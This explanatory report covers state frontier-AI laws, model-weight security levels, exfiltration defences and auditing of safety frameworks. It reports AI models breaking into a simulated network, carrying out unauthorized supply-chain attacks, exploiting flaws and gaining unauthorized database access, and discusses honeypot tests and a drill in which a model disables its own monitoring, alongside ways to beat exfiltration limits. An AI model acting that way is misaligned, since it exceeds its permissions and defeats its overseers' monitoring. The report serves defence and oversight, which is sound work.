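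Employees might report security problems to the state that the company does not. California and Illinois protect those who do so if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents and reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. California defines these incidents more broadly for employee protection than for company reporting. The broader definition includes thefts of weights that cause only "damage to, or loss of, property", so an engineer who guards the weights should be covered. New York's amended act has no section protecting employees.

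California left this gap deliberately: according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm" in response to opponents' concerns. Some limit may be justified, because without one a developer might have to report minor incidents, such as an employee opening the wrong folder. Confidentiality is a weaker reason for a limit, since all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The injury test also delays the report past the time when a warning would be most useful, while police could look for the thief and biological laboratories could watch for suspicious orders.

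### What the earlier bills would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have directly required developers to put in place reasonable "administrative, technical, and physical" protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification before starting to train a covered model. The protections would have had to suit the risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is an attacker with great skill and resources, such as a foreign intelligence service, who gets into an organisation's systems and stays there. The duty would have covered every copy of the model under the developer's control, whether or not it counted as "unreleased".

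"Reasonable" is a legal standard that does not prescribe specific equipment. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared the developer's safety and security protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The standard would therefore have risen as the industry improved. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order better protection, whereas SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty.

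Similarly, an early version of the New York State Senate's RAISE bill would have required large developers to write and carry out a safety and security protocol with reasonable protections, including against "sophisticated actors". It set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The 2026 amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

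| Law or bill | Security duty | When a theft of weights must go to the state | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Describe practices and follow them | If it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Describe practices in detail and follow them | If it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Describe practices and follow them | If it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours |
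| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Put reasonable protections in place before training | If it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| New York, RAISE bill (early version) | Carry out a protocol with reasonable protections | If it is demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | 72 hours |

Either of the earlier bills would probably have required Alder to report the theft by 9 am on 9 March 2028, because a stranger had a model that could help make a biological weapon. If the stolen model had shown no dangerous abilities, Alder might not have had to report the theft. Both bills also covered "inadvertent release", such as an employee posting the weights on a public website by mistake. The current laws might not cover such an accident even if it led to an injury, because it is unclear whether an authorised employee's mistake counts as "exfiltration".

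### Should the law set a minimum?

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for minimum requirements. It points out that SB 53 would let a company announce, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The group preferred the RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections and would have given the state recourse against companies that failed to protect the public. It also wants any federal law to let agencies set formal standards, which could include minimum safety measures based on what companies already promise.

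This argument is stronger for security than for most other parts of a framework. Disclosure works when outsiders can compare companies and criticise the worst, but companies have good reason to redact the details of their security. Although a developer has a strong commercial reason to keep its weights from competitors, the harm from a theft may also fall mainly on other people, for example if a thief used the weights to start an epidemic.

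Part of the case against these requirements is that they are burdensome and hard to meet. *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a 2024 online forum post, called the language on advanced persistent threats the bill's biggest flaw and warned that the bill's controls would make AI companies less productive and give their Chinese competitors an advantage. A company cannot guarantee that it will keep out a determined foreign government. But the post quoted the duty without the word "reasonable", which is in the version the legislature passed. Under that version, a company with sound defences could have lost its weights to a foreign government without breaking the law.

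Detailed rules can also go out of date, and companies may aim for the minimum once they know what it is. These are good reasons not to list controls in a statute, but they are weaker objections to a duty of reasonable care, which changes with the threat. The main drawback of such a duty is uncertainty, since a developer may learn what "reasonable" means only when the state sues it after a theft. Hochul's objection that the RAISE bill was not specific enough reflects a similar concern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her memorandum as promising frameworks with "standardized criteria". On security, however, the amended act standardises only the topic that frameworks must cover. It is easier to comply with than the original bill because it demands less, but it is no more specific about what good protection is.

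Since 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services has required banks and insurers to meet detailed minimum standards for cybersecurity, which include testing their defences and reporting certain attacks within 72 hours. Minimum standards are harder to set for frontier developers because there are few of them, their systems change quickly and some of their likely attackers are governments. But the same department will now administer the RAISE Act and can add reporting and publication requirements. It could probably require developers to report thefts that have not yet hurt anyone and to state which kinds of attacker their defences should stop, but it probably could not require a particular level of protection, since it seems able to add only requirements about information.

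## How could model weights be stolen, and what protects them?

Someone could steal model weights by breaking into a developer's computers, bribing or deceiving an employee, tampering with equipment before it arrives, or walking out with a disk. No single defence stops all of these, so developers have to combine several. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, introduced the commonly used scale for this protection, which runs from SL1 to SL5 according to the strongest attacker each level should stop. The scale assumes human attackers, but by late 2026 AI models could do some of an attacker's work by themselves for a few hundred dollars.

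### Why a stolen copy matters

A developer cannot disable a stolen model, because the copy runs without any connection to the company. The thief can also duplicate it and pass it on. A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses a chatbot, but it cannot cut off someone who runs the model on their own machines.

The thief also escapes most of the safeguards. Some are separate from the weights and stay with the developer, such as filters that check each request and staff who look for suspicious use. Others are trained into the model, such as refusing to help with weapons, but a thief can remove them with further training, known as fine-tuning. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied this method in October 2026 on protein models that anyone can download. It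 found the method effective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

Stealing a model is also much cheaper than training one. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately. A thief needs enough AI chips to hold the model, which a company or government could get, but an ordinary laptop isn't enough. The thief also needs the model's architecture, or how its numbers fit together, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

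### What thieves and leakers have taken so far

According to RAND, a leading AI model had leaked irreversibly at least once, and perhaps twice, by 2024. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Both leaks came through outsiders whom the developer had trusted with a copy, so nobody had to hack the developer. Training each model took far fewer operations than the state laws' threshold of 10^26.

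The best-known criminal case involved AI secrets other than model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. TechSpot reported that Ding moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from Google's network to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, its supercomputing systems and the software that makes many chips work together. Such documents could help a competitor build a data centre for training AI, but would not let it run Google's models.

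Companies and agencies that spend heavily on security have lost other secrets. According to RAND, hackers stole source code from Microsoft, and hacking tools leaked from the Central Intelligence Agency. The public record is probably incomplete, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The short list of known leaks is therefore weak evidence that weights are safe.

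### Nine classes of attack

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack methods in nine categories. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations.

| Class of attack | An example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | An intruder exploits a flaw in software that the company has not updated |
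| Misusing existing credentials | An employee types a password into a fake login page |
| Defeating the access system | The product that checks passwords has a hidden flaw |
| Going around the main defences | A forgotten backup has weaker protection than the original |
| AI-specific attacks | A competitor trains a copycat model on the original model's answers |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | A device nearby picks up signals that a computer gives off |
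| Physical access | Someone enters a data centre and removes a disk |
| Attacks through suppliers | A vendor's software update contains malicious code |
| Human intelligence | A foreign agency bribes an engineer, or gets its own agent hired |

Strong protection against one class of attack does little against the others. For example, armed guards at a data centre will not stop a hacker who has tricked an administrator into giving up a password.

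The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, and they generally saw employees as a significant source of risk. They disagreed more about methods that few attackers besides governments use, such as reading the signals a computer unintentionally emits. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for the strongest attackers, so a company worried only about criminals can give those eight a low priority.

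RAND's analysis covers theft but not tampering, although many of the same defences help against both.

### Five kinds of attacker and five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes according to their skill, money, staff and existing access, and defined one security level for each.

| Level | Attack it should probably stop | Who might attempt it | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
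| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals; capable groups that are not trying very hard | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of all copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Famous criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, restricted interfaces, insider-threat programme |
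| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, isolated storage, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A major power that makes the company a main target | Purpose-built data centres, described below |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A level describes a result, and its list of measures is RAND's estimate of the minimum needed to achieve that result. A company could adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a criminal group, perhaps because it set up one of the measures badly. RAND warned that the lists are not a complete standard.

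SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. A developer that truthfully claims to meet SL2 is well protected against many outside hackers, but not necessarily against the contractor who copied Alder's weights in the earlier example. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

The levels apply to individual systems, so a company might protect its newest model at SL3 and an older, less capable one at SL2.

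### The main defences

Most defences work only if the developer knows where its weights are. If an engineer copies a model to a test server, the project ends, and nobody updates the server for a year, a hacker can steal that copy instead of the well-guarded original. Developers can prevent this by keeping few copies, all on monitored machines, though a popular model needs many because it has to run on many servers at once. In May 2025, a co-lead of a group working on SL5 said in a talk, *Security*, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

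Developers can also limit how many people can access the weights. Most work with a model does not require a copy of them, because a researcher can send the model questions or start a training run through an interface that does not expose the weights. With these limits, fewer employees could steal a copy, and an outsider, who needs to hijack only one account with access, would have fewer accounts to target.

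Even a trusted administrator may be dishonest, careless or under threat. Under two-person approval, nobody can copy the weights alone, so Alder's contractor would have needed a colleague to agree. The rule fails if the colleague approves every request without reading it, or if a hacker controls both accounts. It works better when the approver is on a different team and must confirm the request with a physical security key.

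Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, since a thief can't read them without the key. But ordinary systems decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server could then read them from its memory. Confidential computing addresses this by having the chip keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside a protected area, after checking that approved software is running. RAND included it at SL4 with the qualification "when available". Confidential computing may not stop side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from a chip's timing, power use or radio signals. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists hardening AI chips against such attacks among the neglected research areas that governments should fund.

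These measures all depend on equipment made by others. A network device with a hidden weakness could expose the weights even if the developer's staff made no mistakes. Developers can inspect hardware, keep an inventory of their software, and hold suppliers to the same security standards they follow themselves. They can also pass data through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

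An insider-risk programme is meant to identify employees who might steal or help a thief. It can include training, a way to report concerns, and monitoring for unusual behaviour, such as an engineer uploading hundreds of internal documents to a private account, as Ding did for about a year. But monitoring can make staff feel that their employer distrusts them, and they may then leave or stop reporting their own mistakes.

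Finally, a developer can hire outsiders to try to break into its systems. Designers tend to overlook their own errors, and outsiders may find a forgotten server or an approval rule that one administrator can switch off. For SL3, RAND recommends hiring an elite, well-funded external team, giving it access to designs and code, and having it also test what a dishonest employee could do.

### How long would it take to copy the weights?

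Model weights are unusually large for a secret, and developers can use their size to make theft harder. A model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, would take up 2 terabytes.

A fast data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 × 10^9 bytes per second. Copying the file would take:

2 × 10^12 ÷ 1.25 × 10^9 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

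If the developer limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte (10^6 bytes) per second, the same copy takes:

2 × 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days.

A thief could finish the first copy in about an hour. The second would take more than three weeks, but that delay only helps if security staff are monitoring for theft.

A developer can still serve many customers under the limit because text takes up little data. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes up roughly four bytes. One megabyte per second is therefore about 250,000 tokens per second, enough to answer 5,000 people at once at 50 tokens per second each. Services with millions of simultaneous users, or models that produce video, need much more bandwidth.

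Limiting the total rate of outgoing data matters more than limiting any one connection. If an intruder could send different parts of the file through 100 connections, each limited to 1 megabyte per second, the theft would take about five and a half hours. A thief could also shrink the file to half a byte per parameter. The model might work slightly less well, but copying it at 1 megabyte per second would take under 12 days instead of 23. The limit should also be built into the hardware, as RAND recommends for SL4, because an intruder with administrator rights could switch off a software limit.

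Even a perfect limit would leave several problems:

- Small secrets can still get out. If each of Ding's 2,000 pages held 3,000 characters of plain text, all of them would come to 6 megabytes and take six seconds.
- An encryption key may be only 32 bytes long. If a thief already has an encrypted backup of the weights, sending out the key takes almost no time.
- Someone can carry a disk out of the building.
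- An intruder can use the model on the developer's own servers, or alter it, without sending the weights anywhere.
- A competitor can train its own model on answers that the developer's model gives to paying customers.

A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, deals separately with discoveries about how to build better models, some of which an employee could pass on in a short conversation. It lists 44 methods of attack and proposes five security levels parallel to SL1 to SL5. The lower levels largely match good industry practice, which RAND thinks most frontier developers may already follow.

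### Work on SL5

RAND described what SL5 should achieve, but companies also need designs that engineers can build. According to SecurityWeek, RAND doubted in its 2024 report that current methods could secure future models that have to interact with the internet. Since then, several groups have tried to turn RAND's security levels into detailed standards.

The largest effort to reach SL5 is a task force with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026 and updated in June, has 43 controls and builds on the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The goal is to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029.

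This first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to prepare. A developer can change its password rules in a week, but rebuilding a data centre to stop signals leaking through its walls takes much longer. Under the standard, weights would stay in enclosed areas with a physical limit on outgoing data, and developers would move larger amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks. It is still uncertain whether AI chips that meet the requirements will be available in time, and whether developers could train one model across several sites under these rules.

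RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has the narrower goal of running finished models safely at SL5. The design divides the data centre into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Questions could enter through one diode and answers leave through another, so an intruder would have no ordinary two-way connection.

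Government standards are at an earlier stage. In July 2026, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) connects the draft to the Trump administration's plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The agenda for a NIST workshop (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a data-centre security framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

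An SL3 standard may be more useful to most developers in the next few years, since it covers insiders and organised criminals without requiring new buildings. IAPS recommends this kind of gradual approach, starting with current best practice and adding protection against state attackers later. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wants to go faster. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not produce enough security, even though companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property.

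### AI models as attackers

On 1 December 2026 AISI published a test of whether AI models could break into a well-defended company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, was a simulation of one belonging to an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had not planted any way in, whereas it had done so in an easier simulation that it used in April (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

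| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools during the attack. AISI had not seen this kind of original research in its earlier simulations.

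Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice and respond, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The network was also small, with no cloud systems or real users. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines already inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the models in effect started with a foothold.

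For the security of weights, the lack of defenders matters more than the router mistake, because alert staff might notice an intruder within 15 hours. RAND already assumes at SL3 that an attacker may have unexpected access. For example, a disgruntled employee or a hacker who has taken over an employee's laptop starts inside the network. The models also did not have to move terabytes of data out of the network. At a limit of 1 megabyte per second, a thief who took control in 15 hours would still need 23 days to copy the example model.

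Other results also suggest that the models have limits. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). However, AISI expects its own test to understate what the models can do, because more money, better tools or human guidance could improve their results.

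Progress has been fast. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's easier simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, AISI judged that its new results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that rating by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

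These results weaken an assumption behind RAND's classes of attacker, which is that skill, money and staff usually go together. RAND says the top nations in the SL4 class can carry out their standard operations more than 100 times a year. A hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost would come to $16,800, which a small criminal group could afford. Those runs would not equal a hundred operations by an intelligence agency, which can also hide its tracks, recruit spies and tamper with suppliers' products. But the group would no longer need to hire expert hackers for the part of the work the model can do.

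Cheap attempts also let an attacker try many times. RAND's experts estimated how likely a single operation was to succeed, and the report noted that many attempts would raise the overall chance. Suppose one run has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a company. For $10,000, an attacker could pay for 59 runs at $168 each. If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95 percent. The true figure would be lower against a watchful company, because failed attempts might alert it.

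The five levels still make sense as descriptions of what a system should withstand, but the measures listed for each may need revision. A system that could stop most criminal groups in 2024 might not stop the same groups if they used a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. Defences that rely on an attacker's lack of time or expertise, such as an unusual network layout, will probably weaken fastest. A hardware limit on outgoing data, by contrast, slows skilled and unskilled intruders equally.

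For now, criminals cannot easily get such a model without its safeguards. According to Thesis9, OpenAI gives only approved security users the version that refuses fewer hacking requests. But in July 2026 AISI found that the best models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027, before the first Illinois audits. AISI cautioned that its finding does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. A thief could get such a model sooner and then use it to attack other developers.

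Most real attacks are still less sophisticated. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but said none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Prompt software updates and strong passwords would therefore still prevent many break-ins. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published after the Zero Energy results, was more urgent in tone.

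The attacker could also be the developer's own model. AI now writes much of the code at leading AI companies, and a model doing this work may have legitimate access to internal systems, as an employee would. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized software supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data can restrain a model, as they can a human insider, as long as the model cannot approve its own requests or change the code that enforces the rules.

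## What would an auditor have to examine?

An auditor in Illinois would have to compare the promises in a developer's frontier AI framework with what the company did during the year. Most of the evidence would be test results, approval records, system logs and interviews with staff. The act requires the auditor to report whether the developer kept its promises, but not whether its models are safe enough to use.

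### Three depths of audit

Suppose that Alder, the invented company from the earlier examples, promises to run a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. An auditor could examine that promise at three depths:

1. Did Alder follow the procedure? The auditor checks that the filter was running before customers could use the model.
2. Does the procedure work? The auditor tries to get dangerous answers past the filter.
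3. Is the remaining risk acceptable? If the filter stops 98 of every 100 dangerous requests, someone must decide whether the other two are tolerable, considering what the model could tell the people who sent them.

Illinois clearly requires the check on procedure, because the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied. It requires only part of the check on whether procedures work. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and a control that is documented but not used should not pass. But internal controls are mainly a company's checks on its own conduct, so the auditor probably does not have to attack the filter unless Alder promised that it would perform at a certain level. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

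The Illinois General Assembly's text requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model. The developer judges whether the mitigations are adequate, although the phrase could suggest that the auditor does. The auditor checks that the review took place as described and does not have to agree with its result.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) draws a similar distinction between a compliance review, which examines whether a company follows its framework, and an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. The paper is mainly about voluntary reviews, but Illinois has made something close to its compliance review compulsory.

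### Turning a promise into a check

Many promises are too broad to test directly. Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking them into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures. For example, a company might promise that its written argument for a model's safety will stay accurate after release. The controls could require two named employees to monitor the argument, the company to review possible threats every quarter, and staff to meet to discuss the argument after each release. An auditor can answer yes or no on whether the company does each of these things.

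In this approach, the company or a firm it hires identifies or designs the controls before the review. That saves the auditor time, but it gives the company a second chance to choose easy tests. The auditor should therefore make sure the controls cover the whole promise before checking any of them.

Some wording leaves an auditor almost nothing to check. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called its risk thresholds "speculative" and said the company would keep refining them. An auditor assessing a promise like that can report that the evidence does not allow a conclusion, which is more honest than a passing result.

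Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four kinds:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes
- procedural, such as internal reports and approval emails
- operational, such as staff interviews and watching a process from start to finish
- technical, such as system logs, test results and the auditor's own tests

Structural documents are easy to provide and reveal few secrets, but they mainly describe how a company intends to govern itself. An organisation chart may show that the head of safety approves every release, even if an interview would reveal that the last one happened without her knowledge. Employees may hold back in interviews if they fear retaliation or would gain financially from a successful launch. In Illinois, interviews also depend on the developer's cooperation because the act guarantees access only to "materials".

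Auditors could start with guidelines from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, for auditing companies that provide AI models. These cover evidence on governance, training data, secure development and the management of models over their lifetime, but auditors would have to adapt the procedures as the technology changes.

### The nine subjects besides weight security

A framework in Illinois must address ten subjects, one of which is the security of unreleased model weights. This table gives invented examples of promises on the other nine.

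| Group | Subject | Promise | Evidence | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and tests | Danger thresholds | "We test every new model for help with biological weapons before release" | Test plan, raw results, record of the version tested | The company tested an earlier version of the model |
| Thresholds and tests | Outside assessors | "An outside group has ten days to test each model for hacking ability" | Contract, access logs, the group's own account | The group had access for two days |
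| Safeguards | Measures against catastrophic risk | "A filter checks every request to a model above the threshold" | Settings and logs from the live system | The filter was off for one customer |
| Release and internal use | Review before release or extensive internal use | "A committee reviews tests and safeguards first" | Minutes, papers the committee saw, time of first use | The committee met three weeks after employees began using the model |
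| Release and internal use | Risks from internal use | "We monitor every AI agent that can change our code" | List of agents and their permissions, monitoring logs | One agent could change code unmonitored |
| Incident response | Critical safety incidents | "Staff tell the head of safety within four hours" | Alerts, messages, records of practice drills | A serious alert waited three days |
| Governance | Standards and best practices | "We follow a named risk-management standard" | Comparison of the standard with internal rules and records | The company skipped a review that the standard requires |
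| Governance | Updating the framework | "We publish every material change with our reasons" | All versions of the framework, publication dates | The company dropped a promise without publishing the new version |
| Governance | Making sure staff carry out the framework | "The head of safety can stop a release" | Interviews, release permissions, past objections | A manager overruled the head of safety |

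### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

Developers produce many versions of a model, so the auditor has to check that the company tested the version it released. The auditor also has to check the dates of tests, threshold changes and releases. For example, a model might score 63 percent on a danger test with a threshold of 60, and the company might then raise the threshold to 65 before releasing the model. If the company publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, it may not have broken any rule, but the auditor could still criticise the timing in the assessment of internal controls.

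A test can be well documented and still be uninformative. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A multiple-choice biology exam, for instance, may be weak evidence of whether a model can help someone in a laboratory. An auditor who checks only that the exam took place would miss this problem.

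The auditor should speak directly to outside assessors. A developer's summary might mention an outside test but omit that the testers ran out of time or disagreed with the developer's conclusion.

The best evidence that a safeguard works comes from the system customers use, because design documents show only what engineers meant to build. The auditor also needs a list of every way to reach the model, because a company may filter its public chatbot properly but forget to filter a special version for one large customer.

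### Release and internal use

Companies often use a model internally well before offering it to others. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. An auditor who checked only what happened before a public release could miss such a period entirely.

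The act refers to using a model "extensively internally" but does not define the phrase. The auditor therefore needs to know what the developer counts as extensive use. Most people would not call it extensive if 20 engineers tried a model for an afternoon, but they probably would if 2,000 employees used it every day to write code.

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report on two dangers: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an employee who misuses or steals one. For each danger they suggest evidence on means, motive and opportunity. For a misbehaving model, this would include:

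- means: tests of its hacking and research abilities
- motive: "honeypot" tests, which give the model a tempting chance to misbehave, and logs of past misbehaviour
- opportunity: what the model may access, and whether the monitoring catches it

The guide recommends that developers write such a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. It covers the rules in California, New York and the European Union but not Illinois, though the Illinois clause on internal use matches California's. The guide states that its recommendations go beyond the legal minimum. An Illinois developer could therefore collect none of this evidence without deviating from its framework, depending on what the framework promised.

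### Incident response

A company that recorded no incidents may have had none, or may have failed to notice them. An auditor can investigate by tracing a sample of raw alerts and customer complaints to see what staff did about them. Singer and colleagues report in the Carnegie study *Trust but Verify* that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. If a developer's logs showed something similar but its incident register was empty, the auditor would have good reason to ask why.

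If no incidents actually occurred during the year, a drill can provide evidence. The auditor might ask the company to respond to a made-up report that a model had disabled its own monitoring, and time how long the warning takes to reach the head of safety.

### Governance and changes to the framework

An auditor can best judge a safety chief's authority from past disagreements. If the chief objected to three releases and the company delayed two, the auditor can read the company's reasons for not delaying the third. If nobody objected all year, either the releases were sound or nobody dared to object, and the auditor can probably find out which only through interviews.

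An auditor would need to examine changes to the framework particularly closely. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. The developers' own accounts of the revisions failed to identify 64 percent of the material changes on a strict standard, and 30 percent on a lenient standard that accepts a mention of the commitment or its general type. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and the developers' accounts missed 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

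The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because an AI model classified the changes first, and no person other than Zhu classified them independently. But the basic problem does not depend on the exact rate. Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with an edited copy without giving it a new version label.

An auditor should therefore compare the full texts word by word. Anthropic makes this easy for its main safety policy by publishing a marked-up copy of each revision since version 2.2. However, it has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so the public cannot check its published list of changes to that document. An Illinois auditor could ask for the withdrawn versions.

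Illinois requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification, but not a list of every change. A developer that justified its revision in general terms could argue that it had complied, even if it never told readers which promise it had removed.

### One promise, from claim to finding

Suppose Alder's framework says: "If a model crosses our biological threshold, we will not release it until our biological filter is in place."

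The auditor first uses Alder's internal documents to settle what the words mean. The threshold is a score of 60 percent on a particular test. "Release" means giving any customer access, and "in place" means that the filter checks every customer request.

Next, the auditor lists all the models Alder released during the year. The list should come from the computers that run the models, because the safety team's list might omit a release it never heard about. The auditor matches each of the 12 releases with a test of the same version and finds that four models scored above the threshold, with results between 61 and 72 percent.

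For those four models, the auditor compares when the filter started with when the first customer request arrived. For three of them, the filter was running by the first request. Alder opened the fourth model to customers at 9 am on Monday 7 May 2029. The filter covered the public chatbot from the start, but it did not cover a business customer with a separate connection until 11 am on Wednesday 9 May, 50 hours later.

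The auditor asks Alder for an explanation and learns that the release checklist covered only the main system. The customer sent 18,000 requests in those 50 hours. Alder later runs them through the filter, which flags none.

The finding could read: "Of the four models above its biological threshold, Alder released one 50 hours before its filter covered all customers. The release checklist omitted separate customer connections. Alder should add them and require proof that the filter is running before opening access." The auditor may consider the lack of dangerous requests when judging how serious the lapse was, but Alder still broke its promise. The auditor would probably list the lapse as a material deviation but could still conclude that Alder substantially complied overall.

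If Alder had set its threshold at 80 percent, none of the four models would have crossed it, and the same release would have produced no finding despite the gap in the filter.

### How many records are enough?

The auditor could examine all 12 releases, but a monitoring system may produce hundreds of thousands of alerts in a year. The auditor can examine a random sample of those alerts and calculate how much can be inferred about the rest.

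Suppose 5 percent of the records are exceptions, meaning that staff did not follow the procedure. The chance that one randomly chosen record is in order is 0.95, and the chance that 59 are all in order is:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048, or just under 5 percent.

If an auditor checks 59 randomly chosen records from an alert log and finds no exceptions, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the exception rate is below 5 percent, because a rate of 5 percent or higher would produce that result less than one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent with the same confidence takes 299 clean records, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. For 0.1 percent, it takes 2,995. These numbers hardly change with the size of the log, so 59 records work about as well for a million alerts as for ten thousand.

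If one of 59 records is an exception, the auditor can conclude only that the exception rate is below about 8 percent. To restore the conclusion that the rate is below 5 percent, the auditor would need a sample of 93 records with no more than one exception.

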